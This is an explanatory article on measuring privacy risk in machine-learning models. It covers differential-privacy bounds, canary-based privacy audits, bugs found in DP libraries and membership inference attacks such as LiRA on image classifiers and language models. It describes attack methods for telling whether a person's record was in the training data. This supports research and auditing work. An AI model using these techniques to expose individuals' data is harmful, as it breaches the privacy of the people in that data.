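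Tighter bounds on attack success let engineers add less noise. In one experiment, Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They required that the model raise the chance of reconstructing a record by at most 15 percentage points, whatever the baseline. To guarantee this, an older analysis based on a variant called Rényi DP needed so much noise that the classifier was right only 52 percent of the time, close to chance. The new formula allowed about 20 percent less noise, which raised accuracy to 70 percent. For an image classifier with a limit of 25 points, accuracy rose from 65 to 68 percent. In a simulated database that answers statistical questions with added noise, the formula allowed 15 questions where the standard analysis allowed 5.

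They also analysed the state-level data from the 2020 US census, for which ε = 10.6 at δ = 10^-10. A standard conversion from ε allows an attack's success rate to rise by more than 99 percentage points above its baseline. The Rényi analysis allows 73 points and the new formula allows 52. All three bounds apply to the same release and differ only in how tight the proof is, and even a 52-point bound is a weak guarantee.

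For an attacker who wants to infer a disease that one person in 10,000 has, the paper gives a rise of less than 0.001 percentage points. This looks like a mistake in the units, because any curve that allows a 52-point rise somewhere must allow a rise of at least 0.005 points here. The rise is tiny either way, mostly because an attacker who always answers "no" is already right 99.99 percent of the time, which leaves little room for improvement.

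### Patients with several records

The hospital figures so far are for protecting a single record. For a patient with five records, ε rises from 2 to 10, so the probability of a given result can change by a factor of about 22,000.

The δ grows much faster than ε, because each added record multiplies the δ from the earlier ones by e^2. The total is

δ × (1 + e^2 + e^4 + e^6 + e^8) ≈ 0.0034

This δ is more than 300 times a common ceiling, one divided by the number of records. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the resulting (ε, δ) pair allows a true positive rate above 99.99 percent.

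The curve gives a better answer here too. According to *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026), μ grows in proportion to the number of records, so this patient's five records give μ = 5 × 0.45 = 2.25.

| | One record | Five records |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 2 | 10 |
| μ | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| Highest TPR at 1% FPR, single pair | 7.4% | over 99.99% |
| Highest TPR at 1% FPR, Gaussian curve | 3.0% | 47% |
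| Best accuracy at even odds, Gaussian curve | 59% | 87% |

The person-level guarantee is much weaker than the record-level one, but it still offers some protection, even though the pair alone would suggest it offers none. *Tight End-to-End Accounting* cautions that converting a finished record-level guarantee into a group guarantee generally gives a loose bound, and instead recalculates the privacy loss of each step for a person with several records. The hospitals could do this and publish a separate figure for each number of admissions. They could also strengthen the protection by keeping only one record per patient, which loses data, or by adding more noise. To give a person with five records the protection that one record has now, a simple sum would need five times as much noise.

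The patients with the most admissions are probably among the sickest, so a single record-level figure is most misleading for the people with the most sensitive information. A hospital can at least count each patient's records, because staff know which ones belong to whom. Kulynych and colleagues point out that this is often infeasible for language models trained on the open internet, because facts about one person can be scattered across many documents. A guarantee for each document then limits the risk for one document, but nobody can say how many documents to count for Ana.

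### Reporting risk instead of ε

In *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview from the European synthetic health data project SYNTHIA, Kulynych and his colleague Jean Louis Raisaro argue for stating guarantees as attack risks. Guidelines from ISO and the European Medicines Agency already use re-identification and inference risk, so a hospital that knows only its ε can't show that it meets them. Engineers often need an ε of 5 to 10 to get a useful model, and the usual conversions can turn such values into risks of up to 99 percent, which makes the guarantee look worthless. In one setting, their conversion gave a risk of 26 percent instead of the usual conversion's 99 percent.

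Organisations that already have a policy on ε need a way to convert it to μ. Kulynych and Honkela suggest dividing ε by five, so a policy of ε = 2 with δ = 0 becomes μ = 0.4. They chose this ratio to be cautious about rare events, and say that dividing by three may be enough where rare events don't matter. The hospitals' μ of 0.45 would slightly exceed the more cautious limit of 0.4.

The main objection to a risk figure is that it depends on a chosen baseline. Under the hospitals' curve, an attack can gain 2 percentage points from a baseline of 1 percent, 18 points from 41 percent, and less than 1 point from 99 percent. A hospital that wanted to reassure patients could pick a baseline near either end. Kulynych and colleagues themselves warn that an unrealistically low baseline could turn a risk estimate into "privacy theater".

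The paper suggests tying baselines to recognised kinds of attacker. If the secret is a patient's HIV status, a "marketer", who isn't after anyone in particular, would guess from how common HIV is in the general population. A "journalist", who can look up the target in public sources, would guess from that patient's demographics. The paper leaves the procedures for estimating such baselines to future work. Until those exist, two careful analysts could publish different risks for the same model.

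The hospitals could avoid the choice by publishing only the largest possible gain, which is 18 points, but readers could learn little about rare events from this figure. A procedure that published each patient's full record with probability 18 percent would have the same maximum gain, and no patient would accept it. Publishing μ or the whole curve, together with the privacy unit, is safer because anyone who distrusts the hospitals' baseline can use their own. The objection therefore applies to publishing a risk figure by itself, but not to calculating one.

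Even when compared with a fair baseline, an attack's success rate can hide harm because it is an average. Suppose an attack on the hospitals' model tries to identify patients with the disease that one person in 10,000 has. If it wrongly flags one healthy patient in 10,000, it could raise the probability that a flagged patient is ill from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 400. The attack's overall success rate would barely change, because nearly everyone is healthy and the attacker is right about nearly all of them.

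The baseline also assumes an attacker who already knows everything that could be learned from the other records, so the formula doesn't count guesses based on population patterns as a risk. *RAPID* (2026), which proposes a measure of attribute inference risk, recommends testing for such guesses directly in particular scenarios, in addition to using DP.

Suppose an outside doctor believes that 30 percent of heart-failure patients drink, then learns from the hospitals' model that 90 percent of those with Ana's pattern of admissions drink. The doctor's chance of being right about Ana rises from 70 to 90 percent, well above the 74 percent calculated earlier. The hospitals have not broken their guarantee, because the formula's baseline for Ana was already 90 percent.

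## How can attacks test a formal guarantee?

If the hospitals' claim of ε = 2 is true, an attack with an FPR of 1 percent can have a TPR of at most about 7.4 percent. A tester whose attack reliably reaches 20 percent at that FPR has shown that the claim is false. A privacy audit is an experiment that uses this argument to turn an attack's measured success into a lower bound on ε. If the bound is higher than the claimed ε, either the proof is wrong or the software doesn't do what the proof assumes.

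### An audit step by step

In the simplest kind of audit, the hospitals would do the following:

1. Plant a canary: they invent a patient record that a model is likely to memorise, such as one with a strange history and the wrong outcome.
2. Train: they train 1,000 models on data that include the canary and 1,000 on the same data without it, with fresh randomness each time.
3. Attack: for each model, the attacker guesses whether the canary was in the data, for example by checking whether the model's error on it is below a threshold.
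4. Allow for chance: the tester replaces the measured TPR with the lowest plausible value and the measured FPR with the highest.
5. Solve for ε: the inequality TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ becomes

ε ≥ ln((TPR_low − δ) / FPR_high)

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) adds the corresponding formula for "non-member" answers and takes the higher bound. That audit tests a user-level guarantee, so its two datasets differ by everything one user contributed. To test a patient-level guarantee, the hospitals would likewise have to add or remove all of the invented patient's admissions together.

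For step 4, testers often use Clopper-Pearson limits, which come from exact binomial probabilities. If an attack flags 60 of 1,000 members, the lower limit on the true flagging rate is the rate that would produce 60 or more flags 2.5 percent of the time. Allowing a 2.5 percent chance of error in each of the two limits gives at least 95 percent confidence in the bound on ε.

| Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR_low | FPR_high | Lower bound on ε |
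|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 4.6% | 1.8% | 0.92 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 17.6% | 1.8% | 2.26 |

The first result is consistent with ε = 2, and the second refutes it. Without the confidence limits, the two bounds would be 1.8 and 3.0, which overstates what 1,000 trials can show. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme case of this, in which an attack that flags a single member and no non-members would seem to prove that ε is infinite.

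The number of trials also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can give. With 1,000 trials on each side, even an attack that makes no mistakes gives a bound of only 5.6, so this audit could not refute a false claim of ε = 8.

The tester must also choose the canary and the threshold before collecting the final results. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one can overstate the leakage by chance. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues acknowledge in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) that researchers commonly do this anyway, and that the resulting bounds are technically invalid.

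### A claim that failed

Tramèr and colleagues audited Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD whose published code came with a claim of ε = 0.21 on a standard set of handwritten digits. Their canary was a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They used about 28,000 preliminary models to choose the image and the threshold, then discarded those models and trained 100,000 new ones with the canary and 100,000 without it.

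The attack flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of the others. With very cautious confidence limits, these counts gave ε > 2.79, with a probability of error below one in ten billion. Because of a mistake about averaging, the code assumed that one example's influence on the total was smaller than it was by a factor of the batch size, 4,096, so it added 4,096 times too little noise. The method's designers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise. Two of them, Near and Darais, later wrote NIST's draft guidelines on evaluating DP guarantees, so inexperience doesn't explain the mistake.

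The full experiment took eight processors 50 hours, but Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, requiring about eight processor-hours, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 percent confidence. Auditing a small model therefore takes so little computation that skipping the audit is hard to justify.

### Why a passed audit proves little

*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) defines an audit as a procedure that outputs a lower bound on a privacy parameter with a stated confidence. A claim fails if the bound exceeds the claimed value. An audit cannot confirm a claim, because DP covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every attack, and an audit tries only a few. For example, a lower bound of 0.92 is consistent with a true ε of either 2 or 5.

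An audit can also refute a true guarantee, though the tester controls how often. At 95 percent confidence, up to one audit in twenty could make this error. A team that audits its code every night should therefore require higher confidence or repeat any failed audit with newly trained models.

### Fewer training runs

Training 2,000 models is affordable for handwritten digits, but not for a large language model or a federation of five hospitals. One way to save runs is to use what the tester knows about the noise. An audit based on a single (ε, δ) pair inherits the pair's loose description of DP-SGD. If the noise is Gaussian, Nasr and colleagues estimate μ instead:

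μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(TPR_low) − Φ⁻¹(FPR_high)

For the attack that flagged 60 members and 10 non-members, this gives μ ≥ 0.41, which corresponds to ε ≥ 1.8 at the hospitals' δ. The same counts gave only ε ≥ 0.92 before. In one of the team's tests, the Gaussian curve gave a nearly exact estimate from 1,000 observations, whereas the pair-based method needed 100 million.

Nasr and colleagues also collect many observations from each training run. At every step, they calculate one noisy total of the gradients with a canary gradient and one without, and measure how far each total points in the canary's direction. They then combine the steps using the rule for adding up Gaussian guarantees. This method needs only two training runs, but the tester must be able to see and alter every step.

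Testers can also save training runs by planting many canaries at once. If a tester puts 1,000 canaries into one model and treats them as 1,000 separate trials, the usual confidence limits do not apply, because all the canaries influenced the same model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) presents a valid method. The tester flips a fair coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains once, and scores every canary. The attacker guesses "member" for the highest scores and "non-member" for the lowest, and may abstain on the rest.

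If δ is negligible, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 88 percent for ε = 2. The team proved that the total number of correct guesses is then no more likely to reach any given threshold than if each guess were independently correct with that probability. With 1,000 guesses, ε = 2 allows at most about 881 correct guesses on average, and 900 or more would refute the claim that ε = 2 at 95 percent confidence.

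On an image classifier with 5,000 canaries, an attacker who saw every training step obtained these bounds:

| Proved ε | Audited lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

The canaries also lowered the accuracy of the model with ε = 8 from 78 to 76 percent, which matters if the hospitals intend to use the audited model.

These bounds are loose partly because Gaussian noise makes most guesses unreliable. Under the hospitals' curve, an attacker who must guess every time is right at most 59 percent of the time, which alone would suggest an ε of about 0.4. Abstaining on doubtful canaries raises the accuracy but leaves fewer guesses to count. The method must also allow for an algorithm that usually leaks little but occasionally leaks many canaries at once. DP-SGD probably doesn't do this, but (ε, δ)-DP permits it. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) notes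 that the method stays loose for Gaussian noise even with careful tuning.

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, recovered much of the loss by keeping the scores instead of reducing each one to a guess. A canary's score adds up independent noise over many steps, so it closely follows a normal distribution. The team estimated one distribution for included canaries and another for excluded ones, then calculated the smallest ε consistent with both. For a proved ε of 8, their bound was 6.7, compared with 3.3 for the method of Steinke and colleagues in the same test. Across all the settings they tried, their bounds were 63 to 84 percent of the proved value. Their confidence statement depends on the scores being normally distributed, an assumption the coin-flip method doesn't need.

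Software packages do not always make these differences obvious. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing toolkit from Meta that offers both a one-run analysis and a simpler one that assumes independent canaries. The simpler analysis reports the highest upper confidence limit across many thresholds. This is a reasonable warning signal for a company that wants to avoid underestimating leakage, but it isn't a lower bound on ε, so it can't refute a privacy claim.

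### Auditing a finished model

All of these methods require control over training, which outsiders rarely have. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (May 2026), Cebere, Even and colleagues proposed auditing a finished model using records known to be in its training data and others known not to be.

Unless coin flips decide which records are used for training, members and non-members may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023. An attacker could tell them apart by their topics and vocabulary, even if the model learned nothing and always gave the same output. An audit that treated the attacker's success as leakage from the model would reject a true claim of ε = 0.

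The correction uses a propensity score, the probability, judged from a record's contents alone, that the record is a member. A separate classifier estimates this score without access to the audited model. The audit then randomly discards correct guesses that were easy to make without the model. In the version for Gaussian guarantees, it keeps every correct guess on a record with a propensity of 50 percent, a quarter of those at 80 percent, and about 1 percent of those at 99 percent. Finally, it compares the number of correct guesses that remain with the number the claimed guarantee allows.

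The team tested this on GPT-2 after 37, 75 and 150 passes through a set of Wikipedia articles, with synthetic text as the non-members. The corrected lower bounds on μ were about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, varying a little with the classifier. The uncorrected figures were 0.7, 1.4 and 1.9, but these are not valid bounds because they mix the model's leakage with differences between real and synthetic text. Subtracting the corrected figures from them doesn't show how much each source contributed. In a simulation with a known μ of 0.67, the uncorrected audits eventually produced figures above that value, while the corrected ones stayed below it.

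The correction fails if the two groups barely overlap. When the team compared emails from the energy company Enron with a collection of spam, a classifier could separate them almost perfectly, and the corrected bound fell to zero. The audit could also miss real memorisation if the groups are too similar. For example, if the hospitals used next year's admissions as non-members, many would belong to patients already in the training data.

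A refutation from a zero-run audit is also weaker evidence than one based on coin flips. If the propensity model misses a difference between the groups, the audit will attribute it to the model being audited. The reported confidence also depends on statistical conditions that nobody can check in practice. Cebere, Even and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the propensity model, so that sceptics can look for differences it missed.

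| Method | Main assumptions | Training runs | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs | Independent runs, with and without a canary | From about 1,000 for a crude error to 100,000s | Can approach the true ε, but may need millions of observations |
| Step by step (Nasr and colleagues) | Access to every step; a known noise distribution | 2 | Close to the proved ε |
| One run (Steinke and colleagues) | A coin flip for each canary | 1 | 3.5 for a proved ε of 8 |
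| One run (Agrawal and colleagues) | Coin flips, access to every step, normally distributed scores | 1 | 6.7 for a proved ε of 8 |
| Zero runs (Cebere, Even and colleagues) | Known members and non-members that overlap; accurate propensity scores | 0 | Inherits the looseness of one-run audits and loses more as overlap shrinks |

### Finding faulty code

Which bugs an audit can catch depends on how tight it is. Agrawal and colleagues planted three errors in DP-SGD code with a claimed ε of 8, and compared their method with Steinke and colleagues' method and a 2025 one-run method by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri.

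| Planted error | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise sized for half the actual clipping length | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Records sampled twice as often as the accountant assumed | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

A lower bound on ε above 8 exposes the error. The oldest method missed all three errors, including one that nearly tripled ε, and the second missed the extra training steps. Agrawal and colleagues' method caught all three, but it is suited to errors like these, which leave the scores normally distributed, so a bug that changed the shape of the distribution would be a harder test.

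Even a successful attack doesn't show which line of code is at fault. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that inspects the program as it runs. The tool first runs the program on one dataset and records every call to a function that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers and forces each noise function to return its earlier output. Everything outside those functions should be identical in both runs, so any difference means that private data have leaked without passing through a noise function. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise function differ by more than the maximum declared in the code.

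The team examined 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 violations. The errors were mostly mundane:

- SmartNoise SDK limited extreme values in the data, then calculated its result from the original, unlimited data.
- Synthcity had a formula that could set the amount of noise to zero.
- MOSTLY AI ran two procedures that each used up the full ε, but counted only one, so the true cost could be twice the reported one.
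- Private-PGM assumed that one record could change a score by 2 when it could change it by 4. The original research code had the right number, and the error apparently crept in when someone moved the code to a new package.
- Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, used the exact number of training records in its calculations. Under a guarantee for adding or removing a record, that number is itself private. The leak matters mainly for small datasets, but a user had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

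One bug, in SmartNoise SQL, made the software report a larger ε than necessary, which does not weaken privacy. The team found no violations in several other libraries, including OpenDP and TensorFlow Privacy, but they point out that this result covers only the datasets and code paths they tried. They also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the 13 bugs they found are not a full count. A cryptographic proof that the intended program ran would not have caught any of these errors, because the intended program contained them.

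### The gap between proved and audited ε

Suppose the hospitals audit their model and get a lower bound of 0.9 on ε. If the proof is right and the code matches it, the true ε of their procedure could be anywhere between 0.9 and 2. How the hospitals should read the gap depends on its cause.

A proof may be loose, meaning that the proved ε is higher than the true one. A better proof cut Abadi and colleagues' ε from 9.34 to 1.26, so no valid audit could have come near the old figure except by chance. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that audits now come within about 30 percent of the proved ε in a broad range of threat models. It calls this evidence "surprisingly pessimistic" for the many researchers who hoped that modern DP-SGD proofs still greatly overstated the privacy loss. Nasr and colleagues got close to the proved ε even with ordinary training data,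 provided the attacker could see every update. Better proofs are therefore unlikely to lower ε much for an attacker with that much access.

The statistics alone can also create a gap. Steinke and colleagues tested their method on a simple release of numbers with Gaussian noise, where the attacker saw everything and the exact ε was 4.38. The method could certify only 2.68. Running an audit on a simple procedure like this before using it on a real model shows how much of the shortfall comes from the method.

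The gap between a proven privacy guarantee and the leakage an attack finds is hardest to interpret when the attacker has little access. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model. When Steinke and colleagues let the attacker see only the finished model, the attacks gave weaker lower bounds on privacy loss, and these bounds fell further as the team added ordinary training data. The team suggests that hiding the intermediate models may protect people, or that the attacks may just be poor. Giving the attacker more access can show whether the proof is tight for the attacker it covers, but not which explanation is right for an attacker who sees only the finished model.

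The hospitals' claim must hold against the server's operator, who sees the noisy total from every round, so an audit should give the tester the same totals. If the hospitals tested only the query interface and got a lower bound of 0.3, they could not justify telling Ana that her ε is 0.3, even with respect to outside doctors, because a better attack through the same interface might raise the bound.

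## When is a low attack success rate misleading?

Suppose the hospitals decide that the noise reduces accuracy too much and train their model without it. They no longer have an ε, so their only evidence of privacy is that attacks on the model have failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how strong the attacks were and how the tester combines the results.

### Ten patients in an average

Suppose a tester attacks 10,000 people, half of whom were in the training data. The attack identifies ten members with certainty and guesses at random for the other 9,990 people. It is correct for about 10 + 4,995 = 5,005 people, an accuracy of 50.05 percent, which looks like guessing. Another common score, the AUC, is the probability that a random member gets a higher attack score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and this attack gets 0.501.

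*ImpMIA* (2025) points out that the AUC averages over every false positive rate, including rates so high that no attacker could trust a "member" answer. Researchers therefore usually report the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1 percent. The two measures can rank attacks in opposite orders. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) compared a crude attack that used one threshold for every image with a more elaborate one. The crude attack had the higher AUC, 0.60 against 0.56. But at an FPR of 0.1 percent, it found 0.1 percent of members, no better than chance, while the elaborate attack found 3.3 percent.

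TPR at low FPR is still an average over all the members. At an FPR of 0.1 percent, the attack on the 10,000 people flags the ten patients and about five other members, so its TPR is 0.3 percent. That is three times the chance rate, but most readers would still call the model safe. Adding a million well-protected patients to the test would lower the TPR further without reducing the risk to the ten.

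### The 2024 re-evaluation

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives an extreme example of this, a "defence" called name and shame. It publishes a 1 if one particular person is in the data and a 0 otherwise. In a test on 100,000 records, no attack can have a TPR more than 0.001 percentage points above its FPR, so the defence passes easily.

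Real models had a milder form of the same problem. The experiments used LiRA, one of the strongest known membership attacks. The attacker trains many "shadow models", some with the target record and some without, and fits a normal distribution to each group's scores. The attacker then checks which distribution better explains the score from the model under attack.

The team ran LiRA on 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Across all images, the TPR was 4 percent at an FPR of 0.1 percent. They also calculated both rates for each image separately. An image's FPR was how often the attack flagged it in models trained without it. For the most exposed image, the TPR was 99.9 percent. The most exposed images were mostly mislabelled or unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. In the hospitals' data,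 the equivalents would be patients with a rare combination of conditions or a mistake in their records.

Few testers can train 20,000 models. For their main experiment, Aerni and colleagues trained 64 models per defence and planted 500 canaries, chosen to be about as exposed as the most exposed natural record. They compared DP-SGD with five defences that offer no formal guarantee, one of them in two versions. Both TPR columns use an FPR of 0.1 percent.

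| Method | How it is meant to protect records | Accuracy | TPR, usual test | TPR, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Hides how confident the model is | 88% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Stops the model from fitting its data too closely | 89% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | Teaches a final model using only models that never saw the record in question | 93% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | Learns most features without labels | 88% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
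| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | As above | 88% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | Trains the final model on synthetic images | 92% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | Clipping and noise | 88% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 10^8 | Clipping and less noise | 91% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for still higher accuracy | Clipping and very little noise | 92% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | | 94% | 13.4% | 100% |

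For the five defences, the new test's figures are 7 to 55 times those from the usual test. Some of that increase comes from measuring the worst-off records, since the undefended model's figure also rises sevenfold. But the ranking changes too, and DFKD, which looked like the safest of the five in the usual test, was second worst in the new one.

The team also adapted its attacks to each defence. HAMP scrambles the confidence scores that LiRA uses, so the team ignored the scores and checked whether the model still classified 18 shifted or flipped copies of an image correctly. SELENA has a proof that its first stage leaks nothing about a record when an attacker queries that record alone, but the proof does not cover near-duplicates. If Ana has two almost identical admissions, models that never saw the first may have learned from the second. The attack's TPR on mislabelled canaries was 13.8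 percent without duplicates and 52.7 percent when each canary could have a duplicate in the data.

The most surprising results are for DP-SGD. At ε = 10^8 its formal guarantee is worthless, since the factor e^ε has more than 43 million digits. Yet the most exposed records were far safer than under SELENA or DFKD, which had similar accuracy. Much of this is probably because clipping still limits how much one unusual record can change the model at each step, but Aerni and colleagues leave a proof for realistic data as an open problem. All of these experiments used one image dataset.

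Damien Desfontaines's blog post on the study, *Paper highlight*, blames incentives. Researchers who invent a defence must work harder to build a stronger attack on it, and doing so only makes their paper more difficult to publish. Desfontaines suggests that companies selling privacy products may have the same incentives.

### Which records are exposed

Later work confirmed that averages hide exposed individuals, but also found that the usual tests can overstate vulnerability. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, note that testers normally draw the training sets for all their shadow models from one pool. Because these sets overlap, the models vary less than models trained on fresh data would, which makes members look easier to separate from non-members than they are. If each model uses half of the pool, the variance due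 to sampling falls by about half. The gap between the two groups, measured in standard deviations, then looks √2 times too large, so a true AUC of 0.70 is measured as 0.77. Aerni and colleagues' 20,000 models also shared a pool. If the scores are normally distributed, the same correction would lower their 99.9 percent to about 90 percent, still far above 4 percent.

Jälkö and colleagues found another problem with tests that pool everyone's scores and apply one threshold. An overall false positive rate of 0.1 percent can hide a much higher rate for some people and a lower one for others. These differences can change which defence looks best.

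If a few records carry most of the risk, the hospitals could try to find and remove them. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) presents a way to estimate each record's risk from a single model, and finds the greatest risk in records that the model fits poorly but that strongly influence it. However, the records flagged as high-risk change with each training run. Jebreel and colleagues repeated an experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed. Any two runs had in common about half of the images that either one flagged, but only 7.6 percent of the images flagged in at least one run were flagged in all 12. The overall ranking from most to least exposed was much steadier, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs.

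*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) reports something similar for text generated by fine-tuned language models. Without DP, 77 to 94 percent of the records it examined leaked at least a little, and the leakage per record reached 50 to 100 times its level under DP. But DP also concentrated the remaining risk in a small subset of records. The most exposed tenth of records varied from one release to the next and was hard to predict from the records themselves. The hospitals would have to test every model they release, because a list of patients exposed by last year's model could miss those exposed by this year's.

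### Attacks that detect a date

High success rates can also mislead, and often have in tests on language models. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers guessed which texts were members, often using the model's training cutoff. In WikiMIA, a widely used test set, the non-members are Wikipedia articles written after 2023. Several papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 on such data.

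*SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024) examined six of these test sets with a classifier that only counts words and never queries the language model. It found strong differences between supposed members and non-members in all six. An attack can therefore score well by recognising newer topics. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) removed the difference in dates by drawing both groups at random from the same collection, the Pile. The AUC of one popular attack, Min-K%, then ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 depending on the subset.

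*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that better attacks cannot provide a reliable false positive rate, because calculating one requires knowing how the model would have behaved if it had not seen the text. Testing the model on texts collected after it was trained is a poor substitute.

Once researchers removed these differences, most attacks on language models did little better than guessing. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. A model trained with a single pass over an enormous dataset may retain little trace of any one text, and many non-members share long phrases with members. But most of those attacks were also weak, because stronger attacks like LiRA require many shadow models, and training even one large language model is expensive.

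In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million texts each, and attacked them with LiRA. After a model had trained for one pass on an amount of text suited to its size, the attack's AUC never reached 0.7. Larger models were not consistently more exposed; the AUC was 0.699 with 85 million parameters and 0.553 with about a billion.

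Attack AUC was higher when models saw their training data more than once. It was 0.62 for a 44-million-parameter model that saw its data once, and 0.74 for one that saw half as much data twice. In another model, it rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. This matters for the hospitals because they would train on the same 100,000 records many times.

Since a modest AUC could hide a few badly exposed texts, the team also checked the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently called members of one model's training data, and found that only 713 were. They then tried to make the model reproduce those texts, and estimated that even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. So for this kind of training, the low average doesn't seem to hide a group of texts that LiRA can identify with near certainty. The largest of these models is still far smaller than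 today's leading chatbots, on which nobody has run this kind of attack.

### Rankings that depend on the test

*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) tested how much the choice of attack matters by comparing attacks on image classifiers while varying the data, the type of network, the training method and what happened after training. In "audit mode", the tester knows who the members are and uses this to pick the best threshold, while in "attack mode" the attacker has to estimate a threshold from shadow models.

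The table covers four attacks on a model trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 image classes. RMIA compares the target record with other records. The modified entropy attack measures how confidently the model gives the right answer and applies a threshold for each class. The quantile attack predicts a separate threshold for each record.

| Attack | Accuracy, audit mode | Accuracy, attack mode | TPR at 0.1% FPR, audit mode | Accuracy against DP-SGD, audit mode |
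|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 74% | 67% | 2.5% | 52% |
| RMIA | 75% | 74% | 9.4% | 67% |
| Modified entropy | 82% | 80% | 8.9% | 70% |
| Quantile | 81% | 81% | 0.2% | 70% |

The quantile attack is among the most accurate but identifies almost no members at a low FPR, where the less accurate RMIA identifies the most. A tester who used only LiRA would conclude that the DP-SGD model barely leaks, even though two other attacks were right 70 percent of the time. Relying on one attack could also be misleading for a model trained on other images and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Most attacks fell to between 50 and 60 percent accuracy on that model, but the quantile attack reached 73 percent.

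Changing the threat model can also reverse the ranking of attacks. On ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs, modified entropy scored 63 percent to RMIA's 61 percent in audit mode, but 56 percent to RMIA's 60 percent in attack mode. Chen and colleagues recommend the quantile attack for attack mode because it "consistently outperforms" the others there, but in their own results it came first in only four of six settings and was close to chance, at 51 percent, on ImageNet100.

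These rankings may not hold elsewhere. The team trained only five shadow models for each attack that needed them, whereas LiRA works best with dozens or hundreds. Many of the models were also badly overfitted, meaning they fitted their training data much better than new data. The main one classified 99.98 percent of its training images correctly but only 62 percent of new ones. Even without a definitive ranking, the hospitals should run several attacks and report the worst result if they have no formal guarantee.

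### The case that the danger is overstated

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that privacy attacks pose much less danger in practice than the literature suggests. Suppose an attacker knows Ana's age, sex and postcode, and finds that a matching record was in the training data. Unless the data cover the whole population, the record could belong to someone else, so Ana can plausibly deny that it is hers. If the data do cover the whole population, everyone is a member, so the attack reveals nothing. To learn a hidden fact about her, the attacker also needs that fact to be the same in all the matching records.

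Reconstructing records is also difficult. Testing every possible version of a record with 64 bits of unknown information is as hard as guessing a 64-bit cryptographic key, and an attacker who produces a plausible record usually has no original to check it against. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that differential privacy, which can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points or more, may often be unnecessary.

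This paper is conceptual and has no experiments, but Domingo-Ferrer also co-authored Jebreel's study, whose experiments support part of it. In CIFAR-10 models, standard precautions against overfitting reduced LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1 percent from 10.3 to 2.7 percent. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced it to 0.5 percent. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6 to 97 percent. When the attacker had to choose a threshold without seeing the target's members, and only 1 percent of candidates were members, an average of 49 percent of its "member" answers were correct for the best-protected models.

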